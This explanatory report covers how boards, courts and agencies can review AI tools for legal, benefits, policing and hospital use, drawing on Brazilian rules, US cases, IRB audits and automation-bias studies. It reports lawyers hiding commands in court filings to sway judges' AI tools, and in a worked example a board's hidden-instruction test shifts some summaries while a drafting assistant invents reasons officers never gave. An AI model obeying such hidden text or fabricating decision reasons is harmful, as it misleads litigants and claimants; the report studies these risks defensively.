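The hospital group's board could ask clinicians to list the facts that belonged in a summary and count how many the assistant missed. Some legal work allows the same kind of test, since a board can check whether the cases cited in a draft exist. But a board has no agreed correct answer to check against when an officer decides whether a claimant is too ill to work, or a judge decides whether a driver was careless, because two competent people can disagree on these questions without either having made a mistake.

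Past decisions are a poor substitute. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) points out that records show what happened after somebody had already intervened. Patients who received intensive care may look healthy in the data because of that care, so a model trained on the data may rate similar patients as low-risk. Similarly, a benefits agency usually learns that a refusal was wrong only when the claimant appeals, so wrongful refusals that were never appealed stay in its records as correct decisions.

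The researchers asked 11 models to write prediction software for settings where past decisions had affected the outcomes. Without guidance, the newest models accounted for this effect in 78 percent of responses about employment, 23 percent about child welfare and 2 percent about health care. When the request specified what to predict, which assumption to make and which method to use, nearly all the responses accounted for it. A board should therefore settle what counts as a correct result before it lets a person or a model design the test.

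### What else is different about legal work

Legal cases usually have opposing sides, so a summary that leaves out an argument helps one side at the other's expense. The parties also have a motive to manipulate the tool, which hospital patients rarely have. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) reports that lawyers in Brazil have hidden commands in court filings, for example in white text, to get favourable output from judges' AI tools.

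Judges and officers also have to give reasons for their decisions. If a model writes a plausible reason that the officer never considered, the claimant will argue the appeal against a reason that played no part in the decision. Confidentiality is stricter too, because a court's files include sealed evidence and its drafts reveal how a judge is leaning.

Judicial independence makes it harder to decide who may approve a tool. An order to use or avoid particular software could influence how judges decide cases. The software itself could also influence them if it selects the facts and precedents they see. California's courts address this by separating judges' work on cases from other court work. Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy for its staff and for judges' administrative tasks. The council issued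 only guidance for judges' work on cases.

### Brazil's national committee

Brazil has some of the most detailed court rules on AI. They are in CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The CNJ, or National Council of Justice, oversees the administration of the country's courts. Its resolution sorts uses into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Tools whose results nobody can revise; predicting reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour to justify a ruling; ranking people by social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible; recognising emotions from biometric data | Courts may not develop or use them |
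| High risk | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as crimes; reaching conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case | Impact assessment with public conclusions, regular audits, and usage logs where possible |
| Low risk | Summarising documents; transcribing hearings; drafting text on a judge's instructions, if the judge supervises it and settles the final version | Registration before use and periodic review |

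The court that builds or buys a tool assigns the tool's risk class, so it has the same incentive to understate risk as the US agencies that dropped the high-impact label. A national committee can correct the class, order an impact assessment or restrict a commercial model to low-risk tasks. But a tool needs the committee's approval in advance only if it uses facial recognition or similar biometrics in a high-risk way.

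The committee's internal rules, CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), describe it as an advisory body. It needs a majority of all voting members to raise a tool's risk class, but only a majority of those present to lower it. Judges and CNJ staff can vote, while members from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society may only speak. This protects the courts' independence, but the people who represent litigants have no vote on tools that affect them. The committee monitors breaches and can refer them to a disciplinary body, but it does not discipline anyone itself.

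High-risk and low-risk uses can be hard to tell apart in practice. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf that he reads the file and decides the case before he asks Anthropic's Claude for a draft. He refuses to discuss the merits with a model beforehand because he thinks it would bias him. Another judge, Roberto Corcioli, sometimes gives Google's Gemini only a general instruction in repetitive cases, including the positions he usually takes. He and his staff then check the result against the file. Both judges supervise the draft, but it is debatable how much of the legal conclusion comes from the judge when Corcioli gives only a general instruction. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that decisive stages of judging are still outside the CNJ's control.

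Enforcement has been slow and incomplete. In September 2025 the committee was still planning an inventory of the AI systems in use, according to its minutes (CNJ, 2025). The court in Minas Gerais has its own assistant, which records who used it, on which case and with what instructions. But a judge's aide there told Galf that his office still used private tools such as ChatGPT without reporting it. In Amazonas, the committee that governs the state court's AI is also developing a tool to draft appeal decisions (Gusmão, 2026, *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM*). Someone outside the committee should decide whether the tool is good enough, even though the members know it well.

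### US courts and the opinions withdrawn in 2025

The US federal courts have guidance on AI but no national review that a tool must pass before use. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent judges and staff interim suggestions, including a caution against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the courts declined to publish the guidance. By contrast, the judiciary of England and Wales has a public *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

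A 24-member federal task force has made 30 recommendations, and its chair expects more guidance within a year (InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying Reuters). The task force is advisory and cannot stop a judge from using an AI tool. A separate effort to write court rules for AI is close to being shelved, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

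Some states go further, including New York, whose October 2025 interim policy binds judges as well as staff and covers court work on any device, including personal ones (Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025)). A court system can therefore regulate the tools judges use without directing their decisions.

The federal guidance came out in the same month two judges withdrew rulings containing AI errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion with invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. A lawyer pointed out the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, although Neals did not allow it. In Mississippi, an order from Judge Henry Wingate named people who were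 not parties and misquoted a statute. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. The draft was docketed before its usual review. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes both judges' explanations.

Both judges then changed how their chambers worked. Neals put his spoken ban on AI in writing, FedScoop reports. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Printing the cases is probably the better safeguard, because an intern had already broken Neals's spoken ban, and printing catches an invented case whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

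In both cases the litigants found the errors, not the judges' staff. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose questions prompted the judges' explanations, worried that a person without a lawyer might never have exposed them (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). An aide told Galf about a similar case in Brazil, in which a judgment named witnesses who had no part in the proceedings. The court corrected it after one of the parties questioned it. Nobody knows how many such errors remain, and the US courts' administrators do not track them systematically.

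### What a court can do afterwards

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows that a court may be able to do little about a tool already in use. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge cited the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check their accuracy.

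The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider the scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to include a warning to judges that the method was secret, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the program scored minority offenders too high.

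These warnings describe tests that a review board could have demanded before the state used COMPAS. The appeal court had to decide whether one man's sentence was lawful. It was hard to show that the score had mattered, because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The warnings also left each judge to guess how far to discount the score. Brazil's resolution, by contrast, bars courts from using tools that rate a person's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending and justify a sentence.

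### Advice to a police force

The data ethics committee for West Midlands Police, in England, starts reviewing tools much earlier and examines projects at every stage from first idea to operational use. It has met at least quarterly since 2019 and publishes its minutes. Its members come from universities, industry, the public and voluntary sectors, and policing. But the committee is only advisory, as Gibbons notes in *National police data ethics committee could help build public trust*, so the force can go ahead against its advice.

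Some projects did change. According to a report on Civico, the committee feared that a model of stalking and harassment would produce too many false alarms and missed cases, and asked to see it again after more work. After receiving advice on a model meant to predict the most serious violence, the force said it was redefining the problem (West Midlands PCC's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020)). West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) records that analysts studying knife crime added wider social and economic causes at the committee's suggestion. The committee also warned that the results could lead to overly coercive policing, such as more stop and search.

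The committee had less to do with the clearest case of a dropped project. In July 2020 the force's own data team dropped a project it had found unreliable, and the committee praised the decision (West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020)). Knowing that outsiders would read the results may have encouraged the team to be candid, but the minutes cannot show that.

An advisory committee needs the attention of the people who make the decisions. In March 2024 the chair of the West Midlands ethics committee asked whether a senior police officer would attend future meetings, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). In reply to an information request, West Midlands Police listed four predictive models it was using. One rates the likelihood of knife crime in each square kilometre over four weeks and helps determine where officers patrol.

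*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* evaluates the committee using 26 interviews and other methods. Oswald presents the findings in *Bridging the gap* and suggests improvements for this and other forces. She chairs the committee, so she knows its work well but is not a disinterested judge of it. Interviews can show whether officers took advice seriously, but finding out whether the advice led to fairer policing would require comparing what happened on the streets.

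### Law firms

A law firm's managers can refuse a tool outright, so they can give a review board in the firm real power. Courts usually act only after they receive a faulty document, and can then fine the lawyer or remove them from the case. A few judges intervene slightly earlier. Judge Cronan in New York, for example, requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they personally checked the filing for accuracy.

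A law firm's review board also has to protect clients from one another. An assistant that searches all the firm's files could show one client's secrets to a lawyer advising that client's competitor. The board can test for this by planting invented facts in restricted files and having lawyers without access try to get the assistant to reveal them. If any of them succeeds even once, the board should stop the launch. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion of July 2024 also calls for a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type.

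### Testing the legal drafting assistant

The joint board of the court administration and the benefits agency divides the drafting assistant into four functions: research (finding law), summary (restating a file), drafting (putting a decision into words) and recommendation (proposing the decision). The vendor sells them as one product and had offered a single accuracy score for all four.

| Function | Test | First result |
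|---|---|---|
| Research | 400 legal questions, with law librarians checking every citation | No invented cases; in 26 answers, a real case did not support the point |
| Summary | 150 court files in which only one party had a lawyer | Missed a main argument of the party without a lawyer in 15 files, and of the other party in 4 |
| Drafting | 200 letters based on officers' recorded reasons | 18 letters added a reason the officer had not given |
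| Recommendation | 100 closed claims, which three officers also decided separately | The officers were unanimous on 61; the assistant agreed with them on 57 of those |

None of the 400 answers contained an invented case, so by the rule of three, the rate is probably below about 1 percent. Real cases that do not support the point they are cited for are a bigger problem, because a clerk who only confirms that a case exists will miss them. The vendor therefore changes the software to show the relevant paragraph of the case beside each claim.

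For the summaries, two lawyers read each file before seeing the output, and each lists one side's main arguments. The missed arguments split 15 to 4 against parties without lawyers, and no summary missed an argument from both sides. If the assistant treated the parties equally, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The graders find that people without lawyers often make a good legal point in the middle of a personal story, and the assistant omits the point along with the story. The vendor changes the format so that each side's points appear in that side's own words, with links. On 150 new files, the assistant misses three arguments from parties without lawyers and two from the others.

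Most of the added reasons in the letters were sensible, so they were hard to notice. One letter told a claimant that her medical evidence was out of date, when the officer had refused the claim because of her income. She could have paid for a new medical report that would not have changed the decision. After the vendor limited the software to the recorded reasons, 2 of 200 new letters contained an added reason.

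The board also hides instructions in 60 filings, and four of the summaries change in favour of the party named as the filing's author. The vendor then changes the software to read only text that a person could see on the page. None of 60 new attempts works, but hidden instructions could still succeed up to about 5 percent of the time, so the court keeps scanning filings for them.

### Matched cases and groups of claimants

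The board can test without an answer key whether a model reacts to something it should ignore. It copies 400 disability claims, changes one legally irrelevant fact in each copy, and compares the model's responses to the two versions. Choosing that fact takes legal knowledge. For example, a claimant's address has no bearing on a disability claim under this region's law, but it could matter in a claim for housing costs.

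Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the board first runs the 400 unaltered claims twice, and the recommendation changes in 12 of them. When the board changes the claimants' names to ones common in another ethnic group, 13 recommendations change, seven for the worse and six for the better, which looks like ordinary variation. When it changes their addresses to ones in a poorer district, 30 change, 23 of them for the worse. If the address made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about once in 200 tests.

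Matched cases test the model alone, while summaries can also influence the officers who read them. So the board wants to compare real outcomes across groups of claimants. A higher refusal rate in one group would prove little, because its members may have different kinds of claims. The better comparison is within each group, between similar claims that officers decide with the assistant and without it. A standard approximation gives the number of claims needed on each side:

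claims needed ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the average refusal rate and *d* is the difference to detect. A sample of this size gives the board an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of *d*. To detect a rise in refusals from 40 to 45 percent, the board needs about 1,560 claims on each side. The agency receives 4,000 claims a month, but only a tenth come from people who need an interpreter. If the agency assigns claims at random, half to each side, it will take eight months to collect enough claims from that group. Even then, the board would have to investigate any difference it found, since the officers working without the assistant could be the ones making more mistakes.

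### Should some decisions be closed to AI?

Some people would keep AI out of certain legal decisions however well it performed. Grassley told the Senate that it confirms federal judges, "not computer software", to do the work the Constitution gives them. His argument is about who has authority, so better test results do not address it. A related argument is that a person who may lose their liberty or their children is owed a hearing by someone who can listen, change their mind and answer for the result, which a program would not provide even if it predicted the judge's ruling perfectly.

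One counterargument is that waiting also causes injustice. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that Edson Fachin, Brazil's chief justice, defended AI in the courts by citing 75 million cases. For a disabled claimant with no income, a flawed decision this month may be better than a careful one next year. Access to courts is also unequal. In the US Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals last year, often by hand. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text, according to InternetUA.

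That example also shows a weakness in the reply, because a court can use AI to read handwriting faster without letting it decide anything. Much of a court's delay comes from organising files, scheduling and typing, and AI can do a lot of that work. The reply is stronger where the decision itself causes the delay, as in a benefits office with too few officers. There, an agency could let software grant clear claims and send every possible refusal to a person, because a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without food, whereas a wrong grant costs public money.

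Using AI mainly to relieve overloaded services also risks leaving poorer people with decisions made largely by a machine, while people who can afford lawyers keep getting a judge's full attention. The case for reserving decisions to humans is therefore strongest for prison, child custody and the credibility of witnesses, and weakest for routine entitlements that follow from a few facts.

Requiring a person to sign a decision does not fully protect it from an AI's influence. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert data analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86 percent of their choices about how to analyse data. Judges may resist more, but decisions reserved for people need safeguards against the influence of an AI's recommendation as well as a human signature.

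### The decision on the drafting assistant

The joint board approves research for both organisations for 12 months. Judges may also use summaries, and may have the assistant draft procedural histories and orders once they have written down the outcome and main reasons. Benefits officers may use the assistant for letters under the rule the board had already drafted, which requires them to record their decision first. They may use summaries only in the eight-month comparison, because officers read summaries before deciding.

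Both organisations refuse the recommendation function, for different reasons. The judges on the board rule it out on principle for any contested case, and the board records this so that the vendor does not spend money on a better test. The benefits agency refuses it because of the results on claimants' addresses. It would consider a new application for a version that only grants clear claims, if the application included another matched test on 400 new files.

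Judges do not have to use the assistant. Those who prefer a private chatbot cannot connect it to the court's files, and court policy forbids pasting sealed material into it.

The board must then decide what to tell the parties. In Brazil, the court's system must log when AI helps with a ruling, but the judge chooses whether to mention it (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). Only 5.5 percent of judges there systematically disclose their use of AI (Motta, 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*). Madeira Dezem would make disclosure compulsory, because people may be confused if one judge mentions AI and another does not. But if every document carries a notice, losing parties may blame the software for a sound decision.

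The board requires disclosure that people can use. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges, warns that AI may introduce information the parties have had no chance to rebut. The court will therefore send both parties the AI summary of their arguments and give them seven days to correct it before the judge relies on it. People without lawyers can get help from a court clerk who is not working on their case. Benefits claimants whose files are in the comparison will get the summary of their own file on the same terms. Each letter will name the officer who made the decision and state in plain language that AI helped write the letter.

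## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

Automatic approval, or rubber-stamping, occurs when nobody has examined the proposal in a way that could have led to refusal. The members may have met and signed the right form, but they would have signed it whatever the file contained.

A high approval rate does not prove that approval has become automatic. Suppose two boards each receive 100 proposals. Members of the first approve all 100 without reading them. At the second, hard questions from the coordinator lead applicants to withdraw 25 proposals and revise 40 others. The members then approve 74 of the remaining 75, rejecting one that had not been revised. The approval rates are 100 and about 99 percent, but only 34 of the second board's original 100 proposals were approved unchanged.

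Other signs are more informative, though each can mislead:

- **Time per file:** Nobody can read 200 pages in ten minutes, but a long meeting may have been about something else.
- **Changes demanded:** These count only if they reduce a risk. Rewording a notice usually doesn't.
- **Dissents:** A board that has never had a split vote on a difficult file may have members who defer to the chair.
- **Refusals that hold:** A refused use should stay out of service, and not return a month later under a new name.
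- **Agreement between independent reviewers:** Two people who read the same file separately should usually reach the same decision for similar reasons.

### An invented device and three boards

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical-device company and sent its study to three commercial IRBs, a test Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The device would supposedly help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators had no expertise in the subject, wrote the protocol from material on the internet, and forged a researcher's medical licence.

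One board approved the study by seven votes to none, and its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The company had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device. A quick search of the agency's database would have cast doubt on this, but nobody at the board checked. Nobody asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol either.

The other two boards rejected the study. One asked for the animal results, and its manager worried that the device could cause sepsis. A member of the other board, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

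The board that approved the invented study, which Kutz did not name, was Coast IRB, a Colorado company that had reportedly rejected one of 356 proposals in five years. Two other boards saw serious problems in the same file, which makes it more likely that Coast's review was lax. The rejection rate alone could have meant that its clients sent good proposals. Coast did demand one change, a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, so counting changes would have made its review look useful.

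The test does not show how common such boards were. GAO approached only three, and chose them partly because their initial paperwork was light.

Commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) earn their fees from the companies whose studies they review. Charging the same fee for a refusal only partly removes the incentive to approve, because a company that is refused can take its next study to another board. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office set up a fake IRB that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery. Five other companies enquired.

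A hospital's own AI board does not depend on fees, but applicants can still seek lenient reviewers, for example by delaying a file until a strict member is on leave. The coordinator should therefore choose the reviewers, and applicants should have to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. Hospitals that share a board can pay a fixed annual contribution instead of a fee per file.

### Three minutes per warrant

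Police in the United States often need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system recorded to the second when a judge opened and decided each application.

Judges approved 93 percent of warrant applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. If the count includes applications that officers withdrew, the figures fall to 90 and 97 percent. The median review took three minutes. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo says judges approved more than 3,000 in less than a minute each.

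The researchers do not think the judges were rubber-stamping. Denials took a median of seven minutes, which suggests that judges expected to approve and slowed down when something looked wrong. Approval rates also differed by 15 to 20 percentage points between some judges in the same district, which would not happen if all of them approved everything. But some judges approved nearly all of their applications, and this evidence does not rule out rubber-stamping by them.

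Some of the approvals are hard to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime no-knock search based on an application of nearly 2,700 words. Reading it all in that time would require about 3,500 words a minute, more than ten times a normal reading speed. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not say whose phone it was.

Nobody knows what share of the applications deserved approval, and the data cover one state before 2020. Still, careful review would be difficult anywhere under the conditions in Utah, where judges decided quickly, among many other duties, and heard only from the police. Some officers said they had held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. An AI board has more time, but it too usually hears only from the applicant, because patients do not attend the meeting.

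### When "a human will check it" is not enough

Boards often approve a tool they have doubts about on the condition that a person checks every output. This shifts the scrutiny to a nurse or a benefits officer, whose own approval can become automatic.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment of routine claims. The doctors were signing refusals, but their signatures added as little as automatic approvals do.

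Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he argues the evidence is against this. He also warns that a human overseer can make a faulty tool look acceptable. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the tool. He also told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (relayed by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

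Randomised trials with doctors support his concern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. These averages include the cases without errors and the doctors who did not consult ChatGPT, roughly 30 percent according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reading a wrong suggestion therefore probably had a larger effect than the 12-point difference.

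Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Links to sources can also give false confidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. But in 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of the 25 where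 they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

The doctors recorded their own answers first but still gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions. Requiring benefits officers to decide before they see a draft is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard.

Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. People also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so human checks may be weakest on the most difficult cases.

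Other results are more encouraging. In a trial with lung pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, partly because the model was wrong in only 120 of them. Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) told some doctors how accurate ChatGPT usually was and showed them a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without the warnings, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points.

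A tool can thus improve average results even though people are poor at catching its mistakes. To judge a human-check condition, a board needs an estimate of both quantities in this equation:

errors that get through = errors the tool makes × share of errors the checker misses

The digital department of the four-hospital group asks its board to reconsider letting the records assistant compare medicine lists. The vendor has not yet fixed the fault with injected drugs, so the department proposes that a pharmacist check every list. In the earlier test, the assistant made serious errors in 4 percent of lists, and pharmacists working alone did so in 1 percent. The pharmacists would therefore have to catch three-quarters of the assistant's errors to match their own error rate without it. The board asks for a trial in which someone hides 40 errors among lists from old charts and pharmacists check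 them during normal shifts. They catch 26, or 65 percent. The true share could still be three-quarters, but the board refuses again because the department has not shown that it is.

A human-check condition should not satisfy a board in any of these situations:

- Nobody has measured what share of errors the checkers catch under their normal workload.
- The checkers do not have time. At five minutes each, 40 letters a day take more than three hours.
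- The checkers cannot see the evidence behind the output.
- Checkers must explain each disagreement but can agree with one click.
- An error could do serious harm before anyone had a chance to reverse it.

### Checking the reviewers

A board can run a version of GAO's test on itself. The four-hospital group hires an outside auditor to plant one serious flaw in each of ten full applications over a year. The departments that wrote the applications agree, but the reviewers do not know which ones the auditor altered. In one application, the 300 test cases come from only 30 patients. In another, the auditor deleted a row of failed tests. The auditor reveals each flaw before the vote, so the board cannot approve a flawed version by mistake.

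The reviewers catch eight of the ten flaws. With only ten flaws, the 95 percent interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent, so the board could be missing more than half of serious flaws or almost none. A board that caught 44 percent of flaws would still find at least eight of ten about once in 40 tries, and one that caught 97 percent would find eight or fewer about as rarely. If the reviewers caught 40 of 50, the interval would narrow to between 66 and 90 percent, but at ten flaws a year that would take five years.

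The board learns more from the two flaws it missed. Both were in applications that relied on checks staff had no time to do, so the coordinator now calculates the checking time for every file. The method has limits, because it tests only for flaws the auditor thinks of, and members who expect planted flaws may read more carefully than usual.

Two blind reviews, in which neither reviewer sees the other's opinion, can reveal disagreement that a meeting would smooth over. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them. Raw agreement can be flattering, however. If two reviewers each approve 90 percent of files at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. A standard correction is:

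agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers actually agree on 90 percent of files, the result is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewers can also agree because they share a blind spot, so this measure works best alongside planted flaws.

A board can also assign one member to argue against each application, though the evidence for this is mixed. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people told to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. A board should first look for a member with real doubts and assign an opponent only if no member has any.

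Written reasons help only if the reviewers write them themselves. De Figueiredo and colleagues found Utah warrants in which the judge appeared to have reused the officer's wording, including its mistakes. A board can require members to name the strongest evidence against approval and explain why it did not persuade them. Members would find it difficult to copy this answer from an application that omits that evidence.

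There is little direct evidence that publishing decisions makes reviews more careful, but keeping records lets outsiders study them. The Utah researchers could measure review times because the state had recorded them, but they could not read denied applications because the state does not keep those. A board should keep its files on refused and withdrawn applications. It could also show members their own review times, since judges were shocked to learn that any warrant review took less than a minute.

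Research on taxes shows that the prospect of an audit can make people more careful. De Figueiredo and colleagues propose random audits of judges, though nobody has tested this on warrants. For an AI board, the auditor should decide a sample of files again from scratch, because checking that the minutes are complete would not have exposed Coast. The researchers are sceptical of a minimum time per file, since it would delay applicants without ensuring that anyone reads the files.

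### When review itself does harm

All these remedies take time, and critics of IRBs think that review already costs too much. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, makes this case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), and the law professor Carl Schneider does so in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). One of Whitney's main examples is ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s that gave heart-attack patients aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug. Together the treatments cut deaths by about two-fifths over five weeks. Whitney argues that the long consent forms US boards required slowed recruitment, and that the delay cost thousands of lives. The basic calculation is simple:

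lives lost to delay ≈ lives the treatment saves each year × years of delay

By this calculation, a six-month delay to a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year costs 5,000 lives.

Review can also distort research. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that getting an observational study through IRB review at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

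Defenders of IRBs can reply that much of this burden came from repeating the same review. Federal rules now require most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single IRB. The calculation of lives lost also assumes that the treatment works and that doctors would have adopted it sooner. If a treatment is harmful, as some heart drugs have proved to be, delay saves lives. Some of the effort of getting approval may even be useful. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the inconvenience of applying in person used to deter police from seeking weak warrants.

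This reply is stronger for a risky new treatment than for the low-risk studies that concern the critics most. Paperwork deters careless people with bad proposals, but it also deters busy people with good ones, and a board that asks for more of it can feel thorough without finding any problems. The critics' objection is therefore a good reason to cut review steps that have never changed a decision.

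An AI board can estimate what its own delays cost. In the four-hospital group's trial, the records assistant saved nurses five minutes per handoff. If 500 nurses each prepare one handoff a day, the assistant would save them 1,250 hours a month. At the group's rate of $100 an hour, a month's delay would cost about $125,000, while the board's full review costs only $12,000.

Deadlines speed up decisions but can make them worse. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of US federal courts in which publishing a list of overdue matters made judges decide faster but probably made their decisions somewhat worse. The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when reviewers miss it. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, so the FDA has to act to stop the trial. The company also needs an IRB's approval, and the trial can't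 start until the IRB gives it.

The four-hospital group has a different rule for late decisions in each risk tier. If the coordinator has not answered a low-tier request within ten working days, the applicant may start. A medium-tier request that is still undecided after a month goes to two new reviewers. A high-tier use always needs explicit approval, but after 60 days the chair must tell the directors what is missing and who has to supply it. If the board caused the delay, the directors must lend it staff until it has decided the request.

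## Appeals by applicants, staff and the people affected

Even a careful board will sometimes refuse a good tool or approve a bad one, and an officer using an approved tool will sometimes refuse a valid claim. These mistakes harm different people, who need different ways to appeal. An applicant appeals against the board's refusal, staff or members of the public challenge its approval, and a patient, litigant or claimant appeals against a single decision made with an approved tool.

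It is easy to assume that one kind of appeal will do another's work. A claimant who wins her appeal gets her own payment, but the tool that misread her file goes on reading other people's. The boards in the two invented cases therefore write separate rules:

| Appeal | Who hears it | Grounds | Deadline | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant against refusal | Three members of another organisation's AI board, whom an outside auditor picks | Unfair procedure, a mistake of fact, or a demand out of proportion to the risk | 20 working days | The tool stays off |
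| Staff or public against approval | The board, then a panel picked in the same way | A risk the board missed, faulty evidence, or a broken condition | None | The tool keeps running unless the chair suspends it |
| Claimant against a benefits decision | An officer who had no part in it, then an independent tribunal | Any reason to think the decision is wrong | 60 days, or longer for good cause | Existing payments continue |

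A litigant appeals to a higher court as usual. A patient can ask a doctor from another team to check the chart again, with no deadline.

### When a team appeals against a refusal

In the United States, an IRB that refuses a study must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. The same board then reconsiders the study. The institution's officials may not override a refusal, and federal rules provide no appeal to an outside body. Some applicants can take the study to another board instead. In 2002 the FDA considered making applicants disclose earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after commenters said that shopping for lenient boards was rare or not a serious problem. An undercover test by the GAO in 2009 suggested that these commenters were wrong.

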